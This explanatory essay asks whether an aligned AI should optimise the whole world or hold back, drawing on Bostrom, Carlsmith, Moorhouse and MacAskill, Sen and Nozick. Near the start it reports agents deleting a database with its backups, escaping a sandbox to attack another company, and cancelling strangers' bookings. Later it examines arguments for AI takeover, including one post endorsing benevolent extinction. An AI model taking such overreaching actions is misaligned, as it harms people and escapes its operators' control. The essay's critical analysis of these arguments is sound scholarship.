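# Should an aligned AI optimise the whole world for its operators' values, or hold back?

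## What does it mean for an AI to optimise the whole world?

An aligned AI reliably pursues what its operators intend, whether or not their intentions are good. Its operators are the people or organisation whose instructions or values it acts on. Much alignment research deals with the danger that a powerful system will pursue something nobody intended. Even if that research succeeds, we still have to ask whether an aligned AI whose operators have good values should reorganise the world, and in time much of the reachable universe, if it has enough power to do so.

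Under global optimisation, the AI chooses its actions by how good they make the whole world, taking every region and person into account. Under restraint, it leaves alone anything outside an assigned task or its operators' own affairs, even when it could intervene.

Nobody has built an AI powerful enough to optimise the whole world. But AI agents already act on live computer systems, and some have reached well beyond where their operators put them. *AIs as Modern Genies* (Raghavan and Schneier, 2026) describes an agent that ran into a problem during a routine task in April 2026 and deleted a company's database and all its backups. In July, an unreleased OpenAI model working on a hacking test escaped its isolated environment onto the open internet and broke into another company.

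### Three choices inside one word

Calling an AI "aligned" doesn't specify whose values it serves, how much of the world it applies them to, or what means it may use. In a smaller case from Raghavan and Schneier, an agent got someone a place in a full gym class by working out how to cancel other people's reservations. The agent served one customer, its scope was a single class, and its means was interfering with strangers' bookings.

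An AI's values, the scope of its actions and the means it uses can vary separately, at least up to a point. An AI could serve the values of all humanity while only running one hospital, or serve one man's taste in architecture by rebuilding every city on Earth. In either case it could work by persuasion, purchase or force. People who debate global optimisation mostly assume, for the sake of argument, that the values are good, and disagree about the scope and the means.

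### Scoring whole histories

The usual way to describe an agent with goals comes from decision theory. A utility function *u* assigns each possible outcome a number, higher for better. Actions rarely have certain results, so for each action the agent multiplies the utility of each outcome by its probability and adds up the products. The sum, Σ p(o)·u(o) over all outcomes o, is the action's expected utility, and the agent takes the action with the highest expected utility. Tarsney (2025) points out in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* that this is an assumption about how an agent gets from ends to means. It is compatible with any ranking of outcomes, including a cruel one.

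An "outcome" can be an entire history. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) defines a history as the sequence of everything the agent does and observes, (a₁, o₁, …, aₜ, oₜ), and its utility function gives each sequence a number between 0 and 1. This covers only the agent's own dealings with the world. Other utility functions score the world directly. *Anatomy of Multiversal Utility Functions* gives a small example in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules. The agent lives inside the grid and scores a history by counting "gliders", small patterns that travel across the grid. It counts them at each moment within the whole volume it could ever influence. The agent is a global optimiser because its score takes in everything within its reach.

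Whether a function scores histories or only final states can affect which means an AI chooses. A function that scores only final states gives the same score to a world that its inhabitants agreed to and an identical world that an AI forced on them. A function that scores histories can give the forced world a lower score. So a global optimiser could in principle take into account how an outcome comes about, including whether people consented to it.

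Having a utility function does not by itself make an agent seek resources, because any behaviour fits some utility function. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* explains that this is true if the agent is supposed to rate the history that actually happened above every other. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* gives the example of a creature twitching on the ground, which is a perfect maximiser if its function returns 1 for whatever it in fact does. The drive to seek resources comes from a narrower class of scope-sensitive goals, which are better served the more of the world is devoted to them. Examples are maximising profit, total happiness or gliders.

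### Why a maximiser uses whatever it can reach

Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would tend to do certain things, such as acquire resources, unless someone explicitly counteracted those tendencies. The idea that agents with very different final goals have reason to take similar intermediate steps is now called instrumental convergence. It means we may be able to guess some of the steps a machine will take even if we don't know whether its goal is paperclips or diamonds, the examples used in Arbital's *Instrumental convergence*.

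*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) gives a formal version. It models a universe divided into regions. The agent can act in each region, its actions may use up or yield resources, and its utility is the sum of the values it places on the regions' final states. Extra resources only add to the agent's options, so they never lower the utility it can reach. Suppose people live in one of the regions. Let *u* be the highest total utility the agent can get from the other regions without using resources from the inhabited one, and let Δ be the most that the inhabited region's state could affect its utility. If resources from the inhabited region would replace what was used to extract them and raise the total elsewhere above *u* + Δ, then every optimal strategy extracts resources there. An agent that cares a little about the region will therefore still extract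 its resources if it can gain more elsewhere than it could lose there.

Their toy "Bit Universe" shows what happens when the agent does care. Each region is a row of bits set to 0 or 1. The agent can burn a bit, destroying it to gain one unit of energy, or use one unit to flip a bit. It wants as many 1s as possible and gives some regions more weight than others, but it alters both zero-weight and positive-weight regions. In a region with zero weight, it burns all the bits or all but one, provided there are enough 0s elsewhere to use the energy on. In a region with positive weight, it flips or burns the 0s until at most one remains.

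An aligned AI with good values falls under the positive-weight case, where the result is less sinister than it first looks. If 1s stand for what people really want, a region full of 1s is a good place, though the AI has still rearranged every bit of it. Benson-Tilsen and Soares see two ways to avoid dangerous behaviour: build powerful systems that do not maximise, or give a maximiser a goal whose pursuit changes inhabited regions in ways people find desirable. The second removes the danger, but the AI still rearranges the regions where people live.

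The model's agent trades and cooperates as long as that gains it more than taking things, by force or otherwise. When taking would gain it more, the agent does that instead, unless its utility function penalises it.

The agent in the model is close to omniscient, and Benson-Tilsen and Soares concede that a real system with limited computing power might never find the strategies their theorems describe. Tarsney reports that other philosophers have further doubts. Gallow accepts that some instrumental goals are convergent but denies that power is one of them, and Thorstad argues that the existing formal proofs do not prove what they are meant to prove. Tarsney himself finds some truth in the claim that power is a convergent goal, but thinks it has limited use for prediction, because an agent's options often cannot be ranked by power without knowing its goals. He thinks the prediction is more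 reliable for an agent with a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power.

These doubts apply most strongly to the broad claim that almost any goal leads an agent to seek power. The claim is easier to defend for the global optimiser discussed here, which is assumed to have a scope-sensitive goal and the ability to act on it.

### Bounded tasks

Arbital's *Task-directed AGI*, a page on a reference site about AI alignment, uses the example of painting cars pink to contrast optimising the whole world with a task of limited scope. Suppose there are ten towns with 100 cars each, and the AI's operators own one town.

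- If the goal is as many pink cars as possible, staying at home scores 100. If seizing another town uses up the paint for 20 of its cars, the AI still gains 80 from each, and with all nine it scores 820.
- If the task is to paint one particular car, the score is 1 when the car is pink and 0 when it is not. Painting it at home scores 1. The other nine towns add nothing.

The bounded task is usually safer, but uncertainty about success can still lead an AI to take extreme measures. Suppose the paint job has a 99% chance of success, and seizing the paint factory in the next town would raise the chance to 99.9%. Expected utility would rise from 0.99 to 0.999, and a strict maximiser takes any gain, however small, unless it must give up something else its utility function counts. Benson-Tilsen and Soares cite a speculation by Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, that a machine told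 to prove a single theorem, the Riemann Hypothesis, might consume the Earth to build computers for the search.

So a bounded task needs limited effort as well as a limited result. Arbital's definition requires that the task be achievable with bounded effort and resources, and that its completion should not count for more and more as the AI does more work. Arbital uses the term "mild optimization" for an AI that paints the one car and then stops trying. Impact measures address the same difficulty in a different way, by penalising an AI for changing the world more than some baseline. Benson-Tilsen and Soares considered it an open question whether anyone can build a highly capable system with no incentive to amass resources.

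### Oracles, genies and sovereigns

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom sorted powerful AIs by how they act. According to a reading-group guide, *Superintelligence 15*, an oracle only answers questions, a genie carries out a high-level command and then waits for the next, and a sovereign acts on its own in the world to pursue objectives that may reach far into the future.

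A sovereign raises the question of global optimisation most directly, because it acts on its values without any further human decision. But the guide notes that the term also covers an AI that works in an office and never takes over anything. The problem arises only if a sovereign has a scope-sensitive goal and the power to act on it.

A genie can also end up optimising the whole world. If it is told to make the world as good as it can and obeys without checking back, it has in practice become a sovereign. Bostrom himself thought the difference between the two was slight. In the discussion beneath Arbital's page, one participant blurs it further by imagining a genie that seldom consults its user and otherwise acts on a prediction of what the user would have said. If a genie does wait for orders, whoever gives them decides its scope, and Arbital describes a standing moral hazard because each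 command brings a new temptation to misuse the genie. With a sovereign, the temptation falls mainly on its developers. Arbital's discussion gives the example of a friendly sovereign that runs coherent extrapolated volition, Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal that an AI do what people would want, where they would agree, if they knew more and had thought longer.

Yudkowsky suspects that safe sovereigns may be impossibly hard to build in practice, but he still advises thinking about them first. He suggests that many of the important problems only become apparent when thinking about sovereigns, and that one can check afterwards which of them a more limited design makes easier.

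### Two kinds of world power

A sovereign that succeeded on a large enough scale might become a singleton. Bostrom (2005) introduced the term in *What is a Singleton?* for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, able to prevent any threat to its own supremacy and to control the major features of its domain. A world dictatorship, a democratic world republic or a friendly superintelligent machine would all qualify. A government of the whole Earth would not be a singleton if independent space colonies lay within reach.

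A singleton can hold supreme power and use very little of it. Bostrom imagines one that guarantees security but is otherwise almost undetectable in its inhabitants' daily lives, leaving them to pursue goals of every sort. A singleton is still risky, because a bad one would have no neighbours to overtake it, take in its refugees or set it an example. But holding supreme power is different from optimising the whole world, and an argument against one may not apply to the other.

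The phrase "taking over the world" is similarly ambiguous. In the online discussion *What do you imagine, when you imagine “taking over the world”?*, one contributor defines it as "What you want to happen, happens." Another distinguishes the kind of authority human rulers have had from control in depth. Napoleon at his height could make his brother a king, but if the brother then insisted on a bad decision, Napoleon might have had no real way to stop him. Human rulers work through other people, who misunderstand, delay, change sides and sometimes turn out to be right. Control in depth, with near-total surveillance and perhaps direct influence on minds, leaves people no room to deviate from what the ruler wants.

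Rulers stayed at the Napoleonic level partly because their attention was limited. Another contributor calls this the core bottleneck, since no person or small group can process all the information needed to control a whole world, and notes that loyal AI systems could remove it. Global optimisation in the full sense needs something close to control in depth. An AI with only a ruler's authority would have to leave a great deal to others, whatever its utility function.

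### Is there one scale?

In philosophy, an axiology is a ranking of whole worlds by how good they are. One simple axiology ranks them by total happiness. An axiology doesn't determine what anyone may do to bring about a better world, since a person can think one world better than another and still think it wrong to force the better one on people.

Value pluralism is the view that there are several real goods, that they can conflict, and that no common scale settles how much of one is worth how much of another. The word "pluralism" on its own often refers just to the fact that people with different values live side by side. The best-known defender of value pluralism, the historian of ideas Isaiah Berlin, counted liberty, equality, justice and mercy among these goods, and he did not think values were a matter of opinion. On his view, a person who gives up some liberty for more equality may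 choose well and still lose something real.

A utility function gives every outcome a number, and any two numbers can be compared. If Berlin was right, there are pairs of worlds where neither is better but they are not equally good, and no assignment of numbers represents them faithfully. An AI that maximised a utility function would still rank them, using a scale that its designers or the AI itself had to make up.

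## What is the case for letting a benevolent AI do it?

The case for global optimisation is strongest if we suppose that the AI's values really are good and that it can carry them out reliably. It then runs as follows:

1. An enormous amount of good depends on how the reachable universe is used.
2. Most futures would realise only a small part of that good, including many that their inhabitants would enjoy.
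3. An aligned AI with good values and enough power could realise most of it. People acting separately probably would not, partly because competition would push them towards results that none of them chose.
4. An agent that can prevent a great loss or a great wrong at little cost should not stand by.

Therefore the AI should optimise the whole world.

### The size of what is at stake

*Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) estimates how many potential lives are lost by delaying space settlement. It puts the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours, at 10¹³ stars. Each star could power a planet-sized computer performing about 10⁴² operations per second, and simulating a human brain takes about 10¹⁷ operations per second, so the supercluster could support about 10³⁸ simulated people at a time. If each lives for about a century, every century of delay forgoes 10³⁸ lives, or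 roughly 10²⁹ a second.

Readers who doubt that a simulated person would be a person can use Bostrom's more cautious estimate, which counts only biological humans. If an average star supported ten billion of them, the supercluster would hold 10²³ people, and each second of delay in colonising it would lose more than ten trillion potential lives.

These totals matter morally only if the lives are worth living, which Bostrom considers a weak assumption because people commonly assume this about lives today. The moral view must also be aggregative, meaning that one person's welfare counts for no less because many others are also happy, and it must not discount welfare because it comes later. He thinks the last two conditions can be loosened. For instance, if diversity is one of the things that matter, a growing population may add less and less of it, but the conclusion still follows as long as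 some other significant part of the good keeps adding up.

Bostrom argues that these figures don't justify haste. Galaxies last for billions of years, so settling them a few decades late would lose only a tiny fraction of their total value, while extinction would lose all of it. He estimates that cutting existential risk (the risk of extinction, or of some other permanent and drastic loss of potential) by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than ten million years. By that estimate, spending a thousand years deciding what to do with the universe would be about as bad as a one-in-a-million increase in the risk.

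So the first premise gives a powerful AI a strong reason to keep humanity safe and very little reason to start rearranging galaxies soon. A singleton could keep people safe and otherwise leave them alone.

The case for hurrying is stronger on a "person-affecting" view, which says we owe our concern mainly to people who exist or will exist anyway, because people alive today will die while they wait. Bostrom argues that even a 1% chance of some of them surviving to share in the resources could be worth an astronomical amount to them. But this is true only if extra resources keep improving a person's life without sharply diminishing returns. He admits this isn't obvious, since Bill Gates doesn't seem to have dramatically greater wellbeing than many people of far more modest means.

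The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Astronomical waste* notes that Bostrom used the phrase for the cost of delaying expansion, but that writers now often use it for the cost of an expansion that fails or goes wrong. The case for optimisation depends more on the second cost, because the AI's main job would be to stop people from using the universe poorly.

### A narrow target

In *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) ask how much of the possible value humanity would get if it survived and grew rich, but nobody made a serious, coordinated effort to reach the best outcome. They give extinction a value of 0 and the best feasible future a value of 1, where "best feasible" means at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. They value other futures by comparing them with gambles between these two, so a future is worth 0.5 if having it for certain is exactly as good as a coin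 toss between the best feasible future and extinction. They call a future "mostly great" if it is worth more than 0.5 and a "eutopia" if it is worth more than 0.9.

Moorhouse and MacAskill's test case is a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion very happy people, living on Earth or beyond it, who can do almost anything that harms nobody else. Bargaining has replaced war, and animals suffer very little. They think this world could score far below 1 without its inhabitants ever noticing, although most of us would expect it to score close to 1. It might be too small, since a galaxy full of flourishing lives could be billions of times as valuable as a single solar system. Its people might own digital minds that have moral claims of their own. Or they might have the wrong theory of wellbeing, and fill their world with blissful machines when friendship and achievement are what matter.

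Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that the value of the future may be a product of many factors, so that a low score on one drags down the whole. If ten independent factors each reach 80% of their best level, the future gets 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, of the possible value. It would get 80% if its value were the average of the factors instead. They also run a toy version in which each factor is a random number between 0 and 1. With five factors, the average factor is 0.5 but the average future is worth only about 0.03. Three quarters of futures fall below 0.034, and about one in a thousand gets above 0.48.

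The argument depends on whether the factors that make a world good should be multiplied together. Moorhouse and MacAskill point to a world of free and happy clones, which lacks diversity, and to a person whose life is going well in every respect except for severe depression. These are good examples of one failure spoiling everything else, but they don't show that every factor works this way. If a world's art were only 80% as good as it could be, its friendships would not plausibly lose a fifth of their value.

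Their second argument, which doesn't rely on multiplication, concerns moral views on which the value a civilisation can achieve grows in proportion to its resources. We could still affect about 20 billion galaxies, so on these "linear" views an ideal society filling only the Milky Way would achieve one 20-billionth of what was possible. A near-best future would also require putting resources to very nearly the best use, because the best uses probably produce far more value than ordinary ones. Moorhouse and MacAskill acknowledge the unpleasant consequence that linear views favour a 0.001% chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, over a guaranteed common-sense utopia confined to our solar system.

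A natural response is to say that value has a ceiling, so that beyond some point more galaxies add almost nothing. Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that most views of this kind are demanding too:

- If the ceiling applies to the universe as a whole, which probably contains many other civilisations, humanity's share is so small that the curve is practically straight over it. The view behaves like a linear one.
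- If the ceiling applies only to humanity's contribution, and the view totals good and bad things separately, then a tiny proportion of suffering is enough to spoil a large civilisation. Spread over all the stars it could reach, it adds up to a whole star system of misery.
- If the view subtracts the bad from the good before applying the ceiling, it is more forgiving. But then a million galaxies of good and a million of bad cancel out, and one small utopia around a single star makes the total mostly great. They find this hard to believe.

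*Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* objects that the model's factors, which lie between 0 and 1, can never produce a negative number, although we could easily produce a future worse than nothing. This matters for an AI aiming at the top of the scale, because it would need to know how bad the near misses are as well as how good the target is. A comment in the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* warns that a future worth a hundred-thousandth of the best one need not be bleak, since our own world with all the harm and pain removed might score no higher.

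A narrow target doesn't by itself justify having a single AI aim for it on everyone's behalf. In *Convergence and Compromise*, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) consider a route in which people's moral views partly converge and those who care about the good trade with everyone else for the resources to pursue it. This could steer the world towards a good future without a central optimiser, although they warn that threats and extortion could wipe out the gains. According to *Summary of William MacAskill's "Better Futures"*, MacAskill recommends working towards "viatopia", a temporary condition from which society can guide itself towards a near-best future, rather than fixing on one narrow picture of the best future.

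*No Easy Eutopia* also gives reasons for caution about optimising the whole world. Moorhouse and MacAskill list several ways to lose most of the future's value, including a first powerful generation locking in values it has not thought through, and a society worrying so much about moral error that it becomes overbearing and meddling. A global optimiser could make both mistakes. And if only a narrow range of futures would achieve most of the possible value, an AI whose values are slightly wrong will probably fail to bring one about.

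### Standing by while others suffer

The fourth premise has a more familiar appeal, because most people think it is wrong to watch an atrocity they could easily stop. In Yudkowsky's science-fiction story *Three Worlds Collide*, humans meet an alien species that eats its own children, who are conscious and suffer. The humans decide to intervene by force, but they also look for ways to save the children while preserving the aliens' culture.

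Yudkowsky made a similar case in *Dangers of AI and the End of Human Civilization*, an episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast. He asked Fridman to imagine being trapped in a computer belonging to aliens who move extremely slowly compared with him, and whose society practises something like factory farming. This puts Fridman in roughly the position of a powerful AI among humans. Yudkowsky accepted that Fridman was too nice to slaughter the aliens on his way out, but encouraged him to change their world and to think of this as "world optimization" rather than world domination.

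The philosopher Joe Carlsmith varies this thought experiment in *Being nicer than Clippy* (2024), whose title refers to an imaginary AI that turns everything into paperclips. In his version, Fridman wakes up among peaceful aliens who spend all their resources on making paperclips. Nobody suffers, though nobody is very happy either. Carlsmith thinks Fridman should mostly leave them alone. Fridman might escape to another planet, but he should not seize their government and convert their factories to produce something better.

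Fridman still has the power to take over, still disagrees with the aliens about what is worthwhile, and could still make their world much better by his own standards. The only change from the original example is that there are no victims, and that removes most of the case for taking over.

Carlsmith notes that when we think it right to cross a boundary, it is often to stop somebody from violating another boundary inside it. Child abuse can justify entering a private home, and genocide can justify infringing a country's borders. A rescuer's reason for being in the house ends once the children are safe, but someone who enters to improve things need never leave, because there is nearly always something left to improve. For example, one of Carlsmith's characters, Jim, watches trashy television in a drunken haze and would get more pleasure from Mozart.

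Preventing harm could still justify a great deal of intervention. Moorhouse and MacAskill estimate that tens of billions of animals live in misery on farms every year, and think their suffering may outweigh most or all of the gains in human wellbeing. An AI that did nothing except stop harm on this scale would transform agriculture everywhere. Carlsmith expects a further problem when people can create digital minds on their own computers and make them suffer. He thinks the right to do as you like in your own backyard doesn't cover this. But enforcing that limit could mean inspecting everyone's computers.

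People also disagree about what counts as an atrocity. Moorhouse and MacAskill consider the pro-life point of view, noting that more than 70 million abortions take place every year, over 100 times the number of deaths from homicide. If an AI may use force against any wrong that its operators consider grave enough, one with pro-life operators may use force to stop abortions, just as one run by campaigners against factory farming may use it to stop factory farming. The advocate can answer that perhaps only one of these groups is right, and that we are assuming the AI's values are good. That settles the matter within the thought experiment, but it doesn't help real operators tell whether their own group is right.

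A harder reply is that the distinction between harm and missed improvement is a mistake. If the peaceful paperclip makers stay when joyful people could replace them, a great deal of joy never exists, and someone who simply adds up wellbeing will count that as a loss as great as an equal amount of suffering. Carlsmith partly agrees. He imagines law-abiding, cooperative humans who love paperclips and honestly acquire most of the future's resources, while everyone else keeps a secure and generous share. He would still regard turning nearly all the reachable universe into paperclips as a catastrophic waste. But he compares opposing them to racing another country to settle empty land, which doesn't justify the kind of force we would use against an invader. On his view, the huge numbers in the first premise can give us reason to compete for unclaimed galaxies without giving us reason to take over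 other people's lives.

### Does the case need total utilitarianism?

The first two premises don't require total utilitarianism, the view that we should bring about the greatest possible sum of wellbeing. Bostrom says his conclusion also holds if we value relationships, noble character and the appreciation of beauty. Moorhouse and MacAskill's scale fits moral views that rank outcomes but don't always tell us to produce the best one. And someone who believes in rights and doesn't care about total wellbeing can accept the duty to stop an atrocity.

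The conclusion that an AI should optimise the whole world needs something close to utilitarianism. The case for stopping atrocities extends that far only if we accept that failing to create a good is as serious as failing to prevent an equal harm, and that whoever can create the most good should do so even if the people affected object. An AI that fully accepted these claims would endanger the people it was meant to benefit.

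Carlsmith points out that a pure utilitarian with enough power would kill everyone, because the atoms in human bodies could instead become "hedonium", matter arranged to produce pleasure as efficiently as possible. A richer ideal than pleasure has the same problem, since existing people are very unlikely to already be the best arrangement of matter under that ideal.

One forum post, *What if doing the most good = benevolent AI takeover and human extinction?*, accepts this conclusion. Its author supposes that the best universe may contain nothing but ecstatic experience, and that a benevolent AI would then convert all matter, including humanity, so that no value went unused and no one could reverse the process. The author dislikes this prospect because it conflicts with most of their own values, but puts doing the most good above those values. A commenter replied that the author doubts ordinary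 human values but not the theory that only happiness counts. The commenter asked why, if our feelings persuade us that happiness is good, we should ignore our feelings about everything else.

Utilitarians often defend rules against killing by arguing that people who follow them produce better results in the long run. This argument is weaker for an AI that has no equals because, as Carlsmith observes, the practical benefits of tolerance and respect for boundaries often come from letting agents of roughly comparable power live together without fighting.

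A person-affecting view does protect people who already exist, because it gives no credit for replacing them with happier beings. But it also removes most of the first premise, because if merely possible people lose nothing by never existing, the 10³⁸ lives per century are no longer a loss. The assumption that an unborn happy person is a loss like any other makes the stakes astronomical, and it also makes replacement attractive. Bostrom concludes that for someone who holds a person-affecting view and expects nobody alive today to benefit from space settlement, preventing extinction is very important but does not outweigh everything else.

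The advocate's best answer may be to give up pure maximisation and give some direct weight to what existing people want. Carlsmith thinks this is a large part of being nice. In his view, the fact that the aliens don't want to die is itself a reason not to kill them. He doesn't think preferences are all that should count, since some people's are sadistic. On Bostrom's figures, an optimiser that left our whole solar system alone would give up only one of the supercluster's 10¹³ stars. A strict maximiser would still take that star, but almost any weight on the wishes of the people who live around it would be enough to save them. The advocate would then have to explain why people's refusal protects their bodies but not their homes, customs or plans for their own future.

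## What is wrong with imposing values that are good?

If a person's refusal can stop an AI from turning their body into something better, perhaps it can also stop the AI from improving their home, habits or plans. We can test this by assuming that the AI's values are correct, so that it is right when it judges that someone's way of life is worth little. Any remaining objection then can't be that the AI has made a mistake.

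### Neighbours who make paperclips

In Carlsmith's story, a group of law-abiding paperclip lovers ends up with most of the future's resources. They first appear in the 1960s as ordinary neighbours in a society much like ours, and they mostly want to use their own money to make paperclips. Neatly sorted boxes fill their backyards and garages, and the richer ones own warehouses.

By ordinary liberal standards, the neighbours are doing nothing wrong. Carlsmith's liberal asks whether they break any laws, hurt anyone directly or fail some further, contested test. If they don't, the liberal leaves them alone and hopes for the same treatment in return. Carlsmith compares the neighbours to Alicia, who listens to noise music, and Maria, who collects stamps.

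He calls the wish to interfere with such people a meddling preference. We can picture the world as divided into spheres, each of which properly belongs to some person or group. Property is the clearest example, but people also have authority over their own bodies. Some of our preferences are about the boundaries between spheres, such as wanting nobody to steal. A meddling preference is about what other people do inside their own sphere. For example, I have a meddling preference if I want your garden, and not just mine, to be free of paperclips.

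An axiology nearly always includes meddling preferences, or preferences about how other people live, because it ranks whole worlds, and other people's lives are part of the world. Carlsmith allows that someone could rank worlds only by how well people respect each other's boundaries, but he says this is rare in practice. Most axiologies rank worlds by things like welfare, beauty or friendship, and free people sometimes live in ways that produce less of them. So even a global optimiser with excellent values will find things to change in how other people live.

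Carlsmith also separates two fears about powerful AIs with strange goals. One is that they will attack us by killing people, stealing property or overthrowing governments. The other is that they will steer the future towards things we think worthless. Under ordinary morality, if someone breaks into your home to kill you, you may do things to stop them that would otherwise be wrong, including killing them if that is necessary and proportionate. The second fear could come true without any attack. An AI that wants different things but respects other people's boundaries is in the same position as the paperclip makers, and a difference in values doesn't by itself justify using force against it.

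By the same distinction, an aligned AI with good values is the attacker if it enters the paperclip makers' homes and turns their boxes into something better. They have the same complaint as anyone with an intruder in their home, and the AI's better values don't answer it. Carlsmith adds a practical warning that the more differences in values we accept as grounds for force, the more we should expect either a lot of force or a world in which everyone has the same values.

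All of this depends on knowing what belongs to whom, and Carlsmith admits that we have no settled account of this. He asks whether wild animals have rights to their territory, and whether a government may tax rich paperclip makers to help the many poor people who would rather make staples. In the comments on Carlsmith's essay, tailcalled argues that liberal societies already respect some boundaries too much, for example by letting residents block new housing because it would shade their gardens, which leaves too few homes. Boundaries alone also don't explain why parents may send a child to school against the child's will but may not abuse the child. We usually explain the difference by appealing to harm, but people disagree bitterly about what counts as harm.

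These are serious problems for anyone writing rules for an AI, but they do little to justify entering the paperclip makers' garages, since the garages are theirs under almost any account of property and privacy.

### When everyone has a say about everything

An AI might avoid imposing its own tastes by satisfying the combined preferences of everyone. The economist Amartya Sen (1970), in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, proved that even this can conflict with a very small amount of personal liberty. He asked for a way of combining people's preferences that always finds a best option and meets three conditions:

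- **Any preferences:** It must work however people happen to rank the options.
- **The Pareto principle:** If everyone prefers one option to another, society must rank it higher too.
- **Minimal liberty:** At least two people must each have at least one private choice on which their own preference settles society's ranking. Sen's example of a private choice is whether you sleep on your back or your belly, however nosy the neighbours are.

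No method can meet all three. Sen's best-known illustration involves a single copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover* and two people, Prude and Lewd.

| | Prude's ranking | Lewd's ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Best | Nobody reads it | Prude reads it |
| Middle | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it |
| Worst | Lewd reads it | Nobody reads it |

Prude would rather read the book himself than let Lewd enjoy it. Lewd would like to read it, but would be even more pleased if Prude had to. We can now work out society's ranking:

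1. If the choice is between Prude reading the book and nobody reading it, liberty leaves the decision to Prude. He doesn't want to read it, so "nobody" ranks above "Prude".
2. If the choice is between Lewd reading the book and nobody reading it, liberty leaves the decision to Lewd. He wants to read it, so "Lewd" ranks above "nobody".
3. Both of them would rather that Prude read it than Lewd, so by the Pareto principle "Prude" ranks above "Lewd".

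Prude reading it is therefore better than Lewd reading it, which is better than nobody reading it, which is better than Prude reading it. Whichever option we pick, another one ranks above it.

In this example the two private choices share one option, "nobody reads it", but the problem also arises when they share none. Suppose one person decides between *x* and *y*, and another decides between *z* and *w*. The first person ranks the options *w*, *x*, *y*, *z* from best to worst, and the second ranks them *y*, *z*, *w*, *x*. Liberty puts *x* above *y* and *z* above *w*. Both people prefer *w* to *x* and *y* to *z*, so the Pareto principle puts *w* above *x* and *y* above *z*. Together these rankings put *w* above *x* above *y* above *z* above *w*, which is another cycle. In the only remaining case, both people have authority over the same pair of options, and a conflict arises whenever they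 disagree about it, which completes the proof.

A utility function can't contain a cycle, because it gives every option a number. An AI that maximised one would have to give up something on Sen's list. Suppose it awards two points for a person's first choice, one for the second and none for the third, and adds up the points. Prude reading the book scores 3, nobody reading it scores 2 and Lewd reading it scores 1. So the AI makes Prude read a book that he doesn't want to read. (This treats the two men as caring equally strongly, and a different assumption could change the winner.)

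If each man decides for himself, Lewd reads the book and Prude doesn't, but both would prefer that Prude read it instead. The advocate of optimisation can fairly ask what the point of liberty is if it gives both men a result they like less.

Prude and Lewd agree that Prude should read the book only because Prude wants to keep it away from Lewd and Lewd wants Prude to be exposed to it. One answer is for the AI to leave out these meddling preferences and count only what each man wants to do himself, in which case they would no longer agree. But to do this, the AI must know where one person's sphere ends and another's begins before it combines any preferences, and it can't discover those boundaries just by adding up what people want.

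Another answer is to let them make a deal in which Prude reads the book and Lewd doesn't. The AI could suggest this, and if both accepted, nobody would have imposed anything. But without their agreement, the AI wouldn't have permission to bring about an outcome just because both men preferred it. The deal would also be hard to enforce without spying on them, since Prude would want to stop reading and Lewd would want to start.

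Econlib, an economics website, traces the paradox to the way Sen turns an individual's choice into society's choice. We could instead say that society need not rank Prude's reading at all. Other attempts to avoid the theorem's conclusion have let people describe the same events differently. But according to the science website Mapping Ignorance, the philosopher Hun Chung has proved that even then, individual rights can conflict with the Pareto principle.

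### Could the AI value liberty?

The advocate's main reply is that people care about running their own lives, so an AI that optimised for human values would protect their freedom. Roger Dearnaley makes this case in the discussion beneath Carlsmith's essay. He thinks human values include doing what you like in your own house as long as you don't significantly harm anyone else, so coherent extrapolated volition would include it too. He would combine everyone's opinions, but he thinks yours matter most in your own backyard because you spend the most time there, so the paperclip makers would get to make their paperclips.

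An AI that optimised the whole world for its operators' values could rate as equally good a vast number of futures in which people change their minds, form new friendships and replace their institutions. It might step in only when things were about to go badly wrong. If it scored whole histories, it could also give lower scores to those that involved the use of force.

This is a good reply to anyone who thinks optimisers must be indifferent to freedom. But if freedom is one value among many, enough of something else can outweigh it. Suppose that making paperclips is worth 100 units to one maker, including the value of being free to do it, and that a thousand neighbours each lose 0.2 units from knowing that he does it. They lose 200 units in total, so an AI that adds everything up will stop him. Even if we give his freedom enough extra weight to raise his 100 units to 10,000, just over 50,000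 annoyed neighbours will outweigh him, and a global optimiser would take account of billions of people.

Dearnaley adds that the paperclip makers' wishes should count as long as satisfying them doesn't massively reduce anyone else's utility. If we apply this condition to each person separately, the maker is safe, because nobody loses more than 0.2 units. But then the AI is ignoring small losses however many people suffer them, so it is treating the maker's freedom as a right instead of adding up everyone's gains and losses.

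We could also tell the AI to ignore meddling preferences, including the neighbours' annoyance. That would solve this case, but not cases where taking away one person's freedom would protect the freedom of many others.

### Rights as goals and rights as limits

The philosopher Robert Nozick distinguished two ways of taking rights seriously. One is to treat respect for rights as a goal and try to minimise violations, whoever commits them. The other is to treat rights as limits on our own actions, which we must not violate even to prevent more violations by other people. Nozick called these limits "side constraints" and thought they were the right way to understand rights.

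Suppose the AI predicts that a gifted speaker will persuade ten towns to ban paperclips, and that the police will then raid 10,000 homes. She hasn't threatened anyone or broken any law. If the AI's goal is to minimise rights violations, it should silence her, because one violation is better than 10,000. If rights are instead limits on what the AI itself may do, it may argue with her in public, warn the paperclip makers or help them challenge the bans in court, but it may not silence her.

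People rarely face choices like this, because they can seldom be sure that one violation will prevent many. A powerful AI with good predictions and global reach might face them constantly. So treating freedom as a goal gives people the least security against such an AI.

An engineer could try to write a limit into a utility function by penalising the AI heavily for its own violations and not at all for violations by others. In the same discussion, the AI researcher Steven Byrnes says he thinks an AI could care about results and also have stable preferences about following norms, and he points out that humans do both. The penalty would need careful design, because an AI that minimised its own violations over its lifetime might commit one today to avoid committing five next year, whereas a limit applies to each act separately.

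But an AI that observes such limits isn't fully a global optimiser, because it refuses some actions even when they would make the world better. So the advocate has to choose between an AI that may override people's liberty, because it treats liberty as a value to promote, and one that reliably respects their liberty but must sometimes accept a worse world.

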